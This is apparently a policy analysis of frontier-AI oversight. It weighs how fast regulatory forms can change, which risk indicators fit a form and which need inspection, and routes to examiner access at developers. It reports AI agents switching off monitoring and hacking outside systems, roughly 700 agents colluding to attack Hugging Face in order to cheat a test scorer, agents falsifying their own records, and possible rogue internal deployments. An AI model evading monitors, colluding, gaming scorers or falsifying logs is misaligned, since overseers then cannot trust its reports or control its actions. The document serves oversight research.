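An examiner's ordinary work largely falls outside the Act. OMB's regulation generally excludes:

- a request to a single person or company
- facts that an official observes directly, and unscripted conversation connected with the observation
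- follow-up questions that clarify an answer on an approved form, as long as they are not standardized

The Act also exempts an investigation or audit of a specific firm, but only after the agency has opened a case file on that firm. An investigation of a whole industry or class of licensees doesn't qualify. An agency that sent a questionnaire to every AI developer therefore couldn't avoid clearance by calling it an investigation.

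Suppose an official learns that a model at Ashby AI, the invented developer, has switched off a monitoring program. If another law lets her demand records, she can ask Ashby for the logs that day. But asking all of Ashby's rivals a standard question about monitoring might take 180 days: 30 for drafting, 60 for comments, 30 for revision and 60 for OMB review. At the pace METR estimates, the length of tasks that AI can complete would roughly triple in that time.

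She could write to each rival sooner with questions based on what she already knew about that company. If the questions really differed, they wouldn't count as identical under the Act, but the answers would be harder to compare. Part of the examiner's speed advantage therefore comes from a choice Congress made. Congress could exempt AI reports from the Act, or shorten the process for them, without giving anyone new inspection powers.

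### Two changes to the Call Report

The agencies took almost four years after the 2007 panic to collect a new schedule on conduits and similar companies, but only about four months to collect new data on pandemic lending in 2020.

| Step | Schedule on variable interest entities | Pandemic lending items |
|---|---|---|
| Event that created the need | August 9, 2007, when investors stopped buying conduits' debt | March 27, 2020, when the CARES Act, a relief law, passed |
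| First notice for public comment | September 30, 2010 | July 22, 2020 |
| First comment period ended | November 29, 2010 | September 21, 2020 |
| First report date | March 31, 2011 | June 30, 2020 |
| Reports due from most banks | About April 30, 2011 | July 30, 2020 |
| Time from need to filing | About 45 months | About 4 months |

The paperwork process accounts for only about seven of the 45 months in the first case. The agencies took the other 38 months to produce a proposal, partly because they were waiting for the accounting profession, which in June 2009 changed the rules on when banks must put these entities on their own balance sheets. Banks mostly applied the new rules from January 2010, and FFIEC's *Proposed Revisions to Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report)* (2010) announced the planned schedule to them that October.

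The Federal Register (2011) notice that followed reports that a bankers' association asked for more time because staff would have to assemble much of the data by hand in spreadsheets. The agencies refused because banks already had to separate most of the figures for their published accounts and could give reasonable estimates in the first filing. The notice appeared on January 28, so OMB's 60 days ran until at least March 29, two days before the first report date.

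The new schedule was also only a partial fix, despite the long wait. It covered entities already on a bank's balance sheet and included a line for their commercial paper, but it still had no line for when that paper fell due.

The agencies added the pandemic items much faster because they used emergency clearance. The OCC's *Supporting Statement for Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2020) asked OMB to approve items on Paycheck Protection Program loans, which the government guaranteed to help small businesses. It cites a rule issued on May 15, so it was written no earlier than that. The FDIC's *Revisions to the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report)* (2020) announced OMB's approval on June 12, so OMB took at most four weeks. OMB had already approved two other items on loans that banks modified for borrowers affected by the pandemic.

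The first report date had passed by the time the agencies asked the public to comment. This seems to have caused few problems. The agencies estimated that the pandemic changes together added less than an hour of work to each quarterly report, and they expected to drop the new items once the lending had dwindled.

But the subject was unusually well suited to a rushed form, because Congress had just defined both the guaranteed loans and the modifications, so banks could count them. An agency that wanted to count cases of AI models deceiving their developers would first have to define deception, which might itself take more than four weeks.

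### How AI rules would change

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to issue rules on several subjects, including the minimum contents of safety frameworks. Each rule would need public notice and comment. The Paperwork Reduction Act would also apply unless Congress made an exception, but its review process overlaps with notice and comment. When a proposed rule contains a new form, OMB's first 60-day review runs from the date of the proposal, and the agency doesn't need a separate 60-day notice.

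The department would have to review the framework rules at least once a year and could update them sooner. If it waited for the annual review and then took 180 days to change the rules, they would take about 18 months to cover a danger that appeared just after the previous review.

Coverage thresholds would change more slowly. The department would review them at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. That delay seems unnecessary, because the bill only allows the thresholds to be raised, and developers need hardly any time to prepare for losing duties.

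The outside verifiers could adapt faster. To get a license, an independent verification organization would have to explain how its tests would keep up with the technology, and the department would have to revoke the license if the organization's methods became obsolete. So a verifier could probably add a test for a new danger without waiting for a federal rule, although two verifiers might add different tests.

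The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't bind states. California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, though two-thirds of each house can make an urgent bill effective immediately. The internal-use summaries should be easier to improve because the state could publish a suggested template without a new law, but developers might be free to ignore it.

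In the EU, the AI Office provides the template for training-data summaries and can revise it without new legislation. The Commission can change the AI Act's list of required technical documentation through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months.

The EU's code of practice has no comparable timetable. Work on the first version ran from September 2024 to July 2025, ending about two months after the deadline in the AI Act. A revision should be quicker because the drafters would start from an existing text, but it would apply only to developers that agreed to follow it.

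### Reasons to go slowly

Comments on a proposed form can improve its questions. In the 2010 proposal, the agencies planned to split banks' life insurance assets into two types of policy. Two consultants and an insurer pointed out that a third type, a hybrid of the two, had become more common. Without a third line, banks might have classified the same policy differently. AI developers know even more than banks do about things their regulators have never seen, so their comments could be at least as useful.

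Comments can also lead agencies to remove a useful question. The same proposal would have separated individuals' deposits from businesses' deposits, because the two groups had behaved very differently in the financial crisis. Banks objected that they would have to reprogram their systems, and the agencies dropped the idea. It is hard to know whether that was right, but the run on Silicon Valley Bank later showed how quickly business customers can leave.

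OMB's review puts some pressure on agencies not to collect data they won't use. An agency must show that it can process the answers in time to act on them and, when it asks for a renewal, explain how it has used the information. A small AI office could easily ask for more test results than its staff could read.

Frequent changes also make trends harder to follow. In March 2018, FDIC (2018) instructions still gave commercial paper conduits their own column in the schedule on variable interest entities. By June, FFIEC's *Variable Interest Entities* (2018) had put them in a column with other entities. An analyst tracking banks' conduits had separate figures for 29 quarters but none after that. Similarly, if an AI agency redefined "interference with monitoring" every few months, a rising count might mean only that the definition had become broader.

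An agency could avoid much of this problem by keeping a small set of fields unchanged for years and putting newer questions in a temporary section, as the bank regulators did in 2020. It could also include one open question from the start about whether a model had done anything the developer did not expect. Once OMB had approved the form, officials could send a company follow-up questions about its answer without going through clearance again.

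## AI risk indicators that fit a form and those that need inspection

Adding a question to a federal form can take months, so an agency that oversees AI developers should choose its standard questions carefully and leave other subjects to inspection. AI regulators have no record of past failures to guide that choice, but researchers proposed many measurements in 2026, and developers published figures for several of them.

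### Six tests

A good field on a standardized form meets six tests:

1. Definition: two people with the same records would enter the same answer.
2. Consistency: every firm can measure it in the same way.
3. Durability: it will still mean the same thing several filings from now.
4. Resistance: a firm can't easily improve the figure without reducing the risk.
5. Checking: an official can verify it cheaply.
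6. Use: some answers would lead the official to do something different.

An indicator that does well on all six tests can go on a form. One that is clearly defined but easy to manipulate or hard to verify can also go on a form if examiners check some of the answers against the firm's records or systems. An indicator needs inspection if informed people would disagree about the answer even with every record in front of them. An indicator that fails the sixth test isn't worth collecting by any method.

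| Indicator | Possible field | Weakest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and clusters | Operations in each large run, chips in each cluster | Durability | Form |
| Spending | Research spending on computing and on staff | Use | Form |
| Security of model weights | Average number of people able to copy them | Checking | Form plus spot check |
| Incidents | Count of each defined type, sessions searched | Resistance | Form plus spot check |
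| Dangerous-capability tests | Score, number of attempts, time allowed | Durability | Form plus spot check |
| AI's share of research and coding | Share of computing that agents use on their own, reviewer hours per change | Consistency | Form plus spot check |
| Internal deployment | Models used during the quarter, actions they may take without approval | Checking | Form plus spot check |
| Monitoring | Share of sessions monitored, share of planted attacks caught | Resistance | Form plus spot check |
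| Safety arguments | Date of the latest version | Definition | Inspection |
| Staff dissent and pressure to release | Number of formal objections | Definition | Inspection |

### Computing power and money

Training compute suits a form because a developer plans it in advance and an official can check it against the model's size and training data. Cluster capacity is also easy to check, because chips use a lot of electricity. If each of the 150,000 chips at Ashby AI, the invented developer, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the cluster needs about 210 megawatts. If the local utility is supplying 400 megawatts, Ashby might have left a second cluster off the form.

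The compute figure will become less informative as training becomes more efficient. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would therefore have the regulator review its 10²⁶ threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do. Officials would still need the compute figure to see which companies can build the largest models.

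Total spending is easy to audit but reveals little about risk. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests two more useful breakdowns: how a company divides its computing among research activities, and how much of its research budget goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, so computing makes up 75% of the total. If its computing budget doubles the next year and staff spending stays the same, the share rises to 86%. This could mean that AI agents are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people for, or that it is training a bigger model. Seeing how the company divides its computing among research activities would help an official tell which.

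### Security, monitoring and incidents

A form could ask how many people can copy a model's weights, how many sites store them, and how many serious weaknesses from the last outside security test remain open. These questions have clear answers, but good answers don't rule out theft, because a thief needs only one way in. A developer could cut the number of people with access from 40 to 10 and still have a backup copy on a badly protected server.

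Developers currently describe these controls in prose. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on weight security and internal monitoring, and one redacted appendix. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accepts that details of specific safeguards could help an attacker, and proposes sharing them only with regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. An examiner could also read the most sensitive details on the company's premises, so no copy leaves the building.

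Charnock and colleagues also give a good example of what an inspection can add. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably didn't know about them, so it couldn't have listed them on a form.

Monitoring needs at least two fields, because a developer can watch every session with a monitor that misses most misbehavior. One way to measure the monitor is to instruct a model to sabotage some work in a controlled test and see whether the monitor catches it. If attacks are equally likely in every session,

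share of attacks caught = share of sessions monitored × share the monitor detects.

Ashby monitors all its sessions and detects 30% of planted attacks, so it catches 30% overall. Its rival Birch AI monitors only 70% of its sessions but detects 80% of the attacks planted in them, so it catches 56% overall. A form that recorded only coverage would rank the two in the wrong order. The form could also record detection rates, but a developer could raise its rate by planting easily detected attacks, so examiners should write some of the attacks themselves.

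A developer can also be honestly wrong about its coverage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. If a quarterly form had asked whether the classifier was working, Anthropic could have answered "yes" in good faith at least three times.

Incident counts have similar problems. Chan and colleagues propose that developers record each attempt by an AI system to subvert research, including how they detected it, how much damage it could have done, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. They warn that apparent sabotage is hard to define and that models may hide it, so the count could be far too low.

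Narrower categories, such as "an agent gained access to an outside system without permission", would help and would also cover cases that a general definition might leave in doubt. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

An examiner checking the count would learn little from a random sample. If Ashby reports six incidents in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain 0.06 of them on average. The examiner would do better to read the sessions that Ashby's monitor flagged but its staff dismissed.

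### Test scores that stop changing

Scores on dangerous-capability tests are numbers, so they fit on a form, but they can stop being useful within a year. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which is more capable. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests.

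Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on tests such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the leading models may be close to saturating these tests too. A form field for one test's score might then read 97, 98 and 98 over three quarters while the models' abilities were growing quickly.

A form could instead refer to a list of tests that a technical agency updates, although the Office of Management and Budget might treat a new test as a change that needs its approval. A saturated test could still affect decisions if the rules required a developer to assume its model had the dangerous ability until a harder test showed otherwise. Either way, examiners would have to rerun some tests, because developers have so much influence over their own scores.

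### How much of the research AI does

Automated research gets special attention because it could accelerate every other risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require quarterly reports on it because the group worries that it could make AI advance faster than regulators can update their standards. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the group's plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* in October, while a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

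Anthropic's figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one figure for code, while The Decoder put it at over 90%. Anthropic also uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task after a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

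Anthropic staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from using the Mythos Preview model, according to Charnock and colleagues. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

These figures can all be true. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

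overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research is moving, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team then works 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times as fast overall, even if AI writes all of its code. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic.

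OpenAI uses a different measure, the number of agent-workdays per workday of human labor, which Fortune reports was 3.1 in its research organization in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents run, including agents that other agents start, and dividing by eight. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much useful work the agents did. If faster chips halved the time agents needed for the same work, the ratio would fall to 1.55.

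Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely mainly on auditable measures, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work, and use developers' estimates only as a supplement. That seems the right order. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of Anthropic's February risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. Computing shares are flawed too, since an inefficient agent uses more computing for the same work, but an examiner can check them against the company's logs.

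The blueprint would also require developers to report how much of the agents' output people examine, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess it. A single field for "share of changes reviewed" would be easy to satisfy by clicking "approve". Suppose Ashby's agents make 2,000 changes a day, and 40 employees each spend four hours reviewing them. That is 9,600 minutes of review, or less than five minutes per change. Ashby could truthfully report that people had reviewed 100% of the changes, but anyone reading the report could tell from the reviewer hours that many reviews must have been superficial.

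### Models at work inside the company

Researchers disagree about what counts as an internal deployment. The usual definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues prefer to include any model that does sensitive internal work, such as research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Under the usual definition, Ashby's count would fall to zero on the day it released its model, even though the model was still editing Ashby's training code. The broader definition is better for a form because a public release wouldn't remove a model from the count while the company was still using it in the same way.

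The form should also cover the whole quarter, not just its last day. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a six-week period of unannounced use started on a random day, a form that covered only the last day of each quarter would have a 54% chance (1 − 42/91) of missing it.

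Permissions matter more than the number of models. Chan and colleagues propose a list of the actions AI systems may take and the human approval each action needs. Ashby's list might let agents run small experiments freely, require one person's approval to change training code, and forbid copying weights. These entries are easy to compare across developers, and an examiner could check them by having an agent attempt a forbidden action in a safe copy of the system.

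Charnock and colleagues would add how long models typically work without human direction, reported as seconds, minutes, hours or days. These categories are clear and easy to report, but "days" is too broad because it covers both two days and 20.

If a developer found it too burdensome to answer all their questions, they would give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviors it monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
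- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures it applies to the internal models
- what share of changes to its main training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last of these requires a number, and the other three answers would be hard to check remotely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to a May 2026 METR report, which they describe as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

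### Safety arguments and staff concerns

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A form can record when a developer last updated it but can't show whether the argument is sound. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research found that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A field for reporting whether full automation was near wouldn't have exposed that omission.

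These arguments also change during review. METR (2026) published one review of the original report and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to Charnock and colleagues, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer update its report on internal use when something invalidates the previous safety case. That is sensible, but the developer would have to recognize that its own argument had failed.

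A voluntary report can still reveal a lot. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the 186-page August edition because it contained much new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. But this judgment assumed that the company had not left out the worst. An examiner with access to the underlying records could test that assumption.

A count of formal staff objections would be even harder to interpret. If Birch reports 12 objections to a release and Ashby reports none, Birch may have a more dangerous model, or its employees may feel safer speaking up. If officials treated a high number as a bad sign, managers would have a reason to discourage objections.

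Public statements by employees are only a rough indicator of risk. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to prepare, with other countries, to control the speed of automated AI research. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI cited several whistleblower accounts from that summer. The employees' letter shows widespread concern about the industry, but not whether Ashby's managers cut a four-week test to one week to meet a launch date. An examiner could find out by comparing the original test plan with the final one and asking the testers separately why it changed.

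### Where experts disagree

Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics promising for confidential reporting to governments. Two are the computing and spending breakdowns, which fit a form well. The third is a count of attempts at subversion. The fourth is how far AI influences high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. Companies would measure this influence by surveying the staff involved.

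That last metric does badly on the test of definition, because two managers who read the same AI-written memo could easily disagree about how much it influenced them. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that staff may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role. An examiner could read the memo, see what options it left out and ask why nobody considered them. The form could usefully list the decisions that involved AI, but examiners should judge its influence during inspections.

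Charnock and colleagues are more willing to rely on written reports because they think developers have little incentive to mislead. They argue that regulators could later hold a developer to what it wrote. That seems too optimistic, since weak banks understated their trading risk even though supervisors could later check it against actual losses. An AI developer under pressure to release a model might also understate its risks.

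Bodkin and colleagues doubt that metrics alone can control automated research, because nobody has established what level of automation is too risky. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues also think that existing metrics don't show whether staff understand what their agents have built, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

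In a proposed interview called a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, but they don't have to explain a model's behavior better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, they must pause the work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. Developers can appeal the result.

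Such audits would test something that no form measures, and the possibility of an audit could encourage staff to review agents' work more carefully. The main difficulty is that one auditor might fail a team that another would pass. A failed audit could also delay an important release, so developers would probably dispute borderline failures.

Periodic reporting and on-site access work better together. An agency could use quarterly figures to decide which teams to interview, such as any team whose review time per change had halved since the last filing. It wouldn't need to know what level of automation was dangerous, only which shifts in the figures were large enough to ask about. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would similarly let the regulator examine a developer when something in a filing warranted it.

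### From inspection to form

Some indicators that need inspection now could be reported on a form as people learn to measure them. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, for a standard way to label AI-generated code. If every developer's software applied the same labels automatically, AI's share of the code would be easy to calculate. Epoch AI's automation scale could similarly make reports on research comparable if companies agreed on when a model "leads" a task.

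Examiners could test a definition before putting it on the form. Suppose two of them separately read the same 200 sessions for interference with monitoring, and each flags five. If they flag completely different sessions, they still agree about the other 190, so their agreement rate is 95% even though they haven't agreed on a single case of interference. The agency should look at the overlap among the flagged sessions rather than the overall agreement rate, and rewrite the definition until most of the flagged sessions match.

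The new field could then stay in a temporary section of the form for a year while examiners compared developers' answers with their own findings. If the answers matched, examiners could check that subject less often and use the time for newer subjects.

Some indicators will have to move from the form back to inspection. When a dangerous-capability test saturates and no harder one is ready, examiners would need to watch the model work and talk to the people who use it every day. Figures on human review could also require inspection again if agents start producing so much work that nobody can say what counts as a single change.

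## Legal and practical routes to discretionary access at AI developers

An examiner needs access to the company to judge a safety argument or find out why a test ended early. In the United States, outsiders mostly see a frontier developer's unreleased models at the developer's invitation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes access that companies grant at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. The EU already has legal powers to demand more, and several US proposals would create such powers.

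| Route | Who looks | At what | Who decides when | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisors (Wills's proposal) | Officials | Documents, meetings, staff, test results | The supervisor | Delay releases, require changes, revoke licenses |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, models, source code | The Commission | Require fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines |
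| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Unredacted records, staff, systems | The verifier or the Commerce Department | Verifier recommends fixes; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Yearly, by law | Attorney general can seek penalties |
| Voluntary access | Government testers or outside researchers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer | None |

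### Government supervisors

Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. A developer that refused officials access could then lose the right to train its next model, a much stronger threat than a fine.

Officials could read reports, request more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

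Under this plan, supervisors can both ask questions and act on the answers. A supervisor who learned that an unreleased model had a dangerous new ability could restrict its use that week, whereas an outside researcher could only write a report, which might go unread.

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model through a software interface, or to the source code. The Act's article on evaluations doesn't mention interviews or office visits, so officials may find it easier to examine a model than to question the people who built it.

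The Commission seems to have used only the first of these powers, requests for information, on the two developers whose agents hacked outside organizations. In October 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

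The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. If the exemption covers such models, the Commission will have less power over them than over released models, even though outsiders know less about them.

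### Licensed verifiers and hired auditors

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to give its independent verification organization timely access, on request, to records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

The verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer would have no right to approve it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that plan was adequate.

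The bill would require faster reporting of urgent findings. A verifier that no longer stood by an earlier favorable finding would have seven days to say so. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. But the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as that in California's SB 53, so an agent that hacked one company might not meet it.

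A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill's revenue test, very large developers earn at least $4.6 million a day, so one with something to hide could afford to stall. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order access, which would probably worry the developer more than the penalty.

Illinois will give auditors similar access for a narrower purpose. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor will get all materials reasonably necessary to check whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. A developer that wrote an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily.

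Illinois officials may also see less than the auditor does. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep a copy. Yet Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The federal bill handles this better, since Commerce and the Attorney General could demand a verifier's unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

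California took a softer approach in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a framework for designating verification organizations starting January 1. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer can presumably turn a verifier away. Governor Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws could still be useful if they increase the supply of qualified auditors before another law requires developers to hire them.

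### Six days at OpenAI

The best evidence of what access can reveal comes from a voluntary investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software cache, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

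METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed these events. OpenAI planned to host them for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

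The extra days helped the investigators identify an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others, which a report written after two days might have missed. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of nearly 1,200 on the third visit. They then realized that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to the coordinating agent.

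They also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell. A reporting form written before July is very unlikely to have covered any of this. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, omitted the number of agents involved, though the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

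OpenAI limited the investigation in important ways. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They had to ask for data instead of searching the company's systems.

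Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behavior behind the attack. That may be the most useful finding for preventing another attack, but METR's agreement did not allow METR to check it. Axios also reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. A subpoena can compel answers that a voluntary agreement leaves out, but officials usually issue one only after something has gone wrong.

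The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR caught them making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. The work also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, though METR took no payment. A government investigator would face the same volume of text and should probably have the money to analyze it with another company's model.

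METR had more freedom over publication in its earlier review of four developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report. However, any company could have dropped out partway through without METR telling the public. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

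### Outsiders with a desk at the company

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that six days is far too short and that access shouldn't depend on an invitation. He wants the US government to secure access for groups like METR, both to investigate incidents and to keep a few people permanently inside each developer. Those people would read the staff's chat channels, check logs and ask to speak with executives.

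He prefers outside groups to officials for four reasons:

- The government lacks the expertise, while the outside groups have it and can hire quickly.
- Several agencies are fighting over AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins.
- The groups already know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking if officials joined the conversation.
- Permanent access is so intrusive that he wants some distance between the people who have it and the government.

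The first reason is the most convincing, although officials would still need enough expertise to understand what the outsiders told them. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the outsiders would report to the government anyway.

Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, so he would start with a request from the White House, which developers would be reluctant to refuse. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring external safety auditors is a step in this direction, but an auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than one who worked at the company every day.

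### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a similar AI regulator.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA might operate. US frontier developers would have to join. Its examiners would audit them at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release, including models used only inside the company. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and finally to a federal court. If the body failed to write a rule the agency had asked for, the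 agency could write it instead.

Google's version would begin later in a model's life. In the plan that Nguyen and colleagues describe, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. By then, a company may already have used the model internally for months.

A private body's main advantage is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas says one costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The worry is that the industry would be paying its own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis.

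Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power. This would dilute each developer's influence, but some companies, including Google, both supply computing power and build frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues would fund standard-setting only with non-industry money. They would also put multiyear funding and model access in the same agreement, so that it is harder for a company to quietly withdraw either.

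### Capture, secrets, politics and cost

Every route risks capture. METR is unusually frank about this, saying that it depends on good relationships with companies and that in the four-company review it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leicht replies that evaluators could be tougher once the government required developers to let them in. That seems right, but the FRONTIER Act would still let each developer choose its verifier. Commerce could revoke the license of a verifier that overlooked serious problems, but the verifier might worry more about losing a client. If Commerce assigned the verifiers, a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with another contract.

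Nguyen and colleagues, like Wills, worry that spies would target whoever holds the developers' secrets. They suggest separate levels of disclosure for public ratings, confidential findings and classified details. The Hugging Face investigation shows that investigators can see more than they publish. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one.

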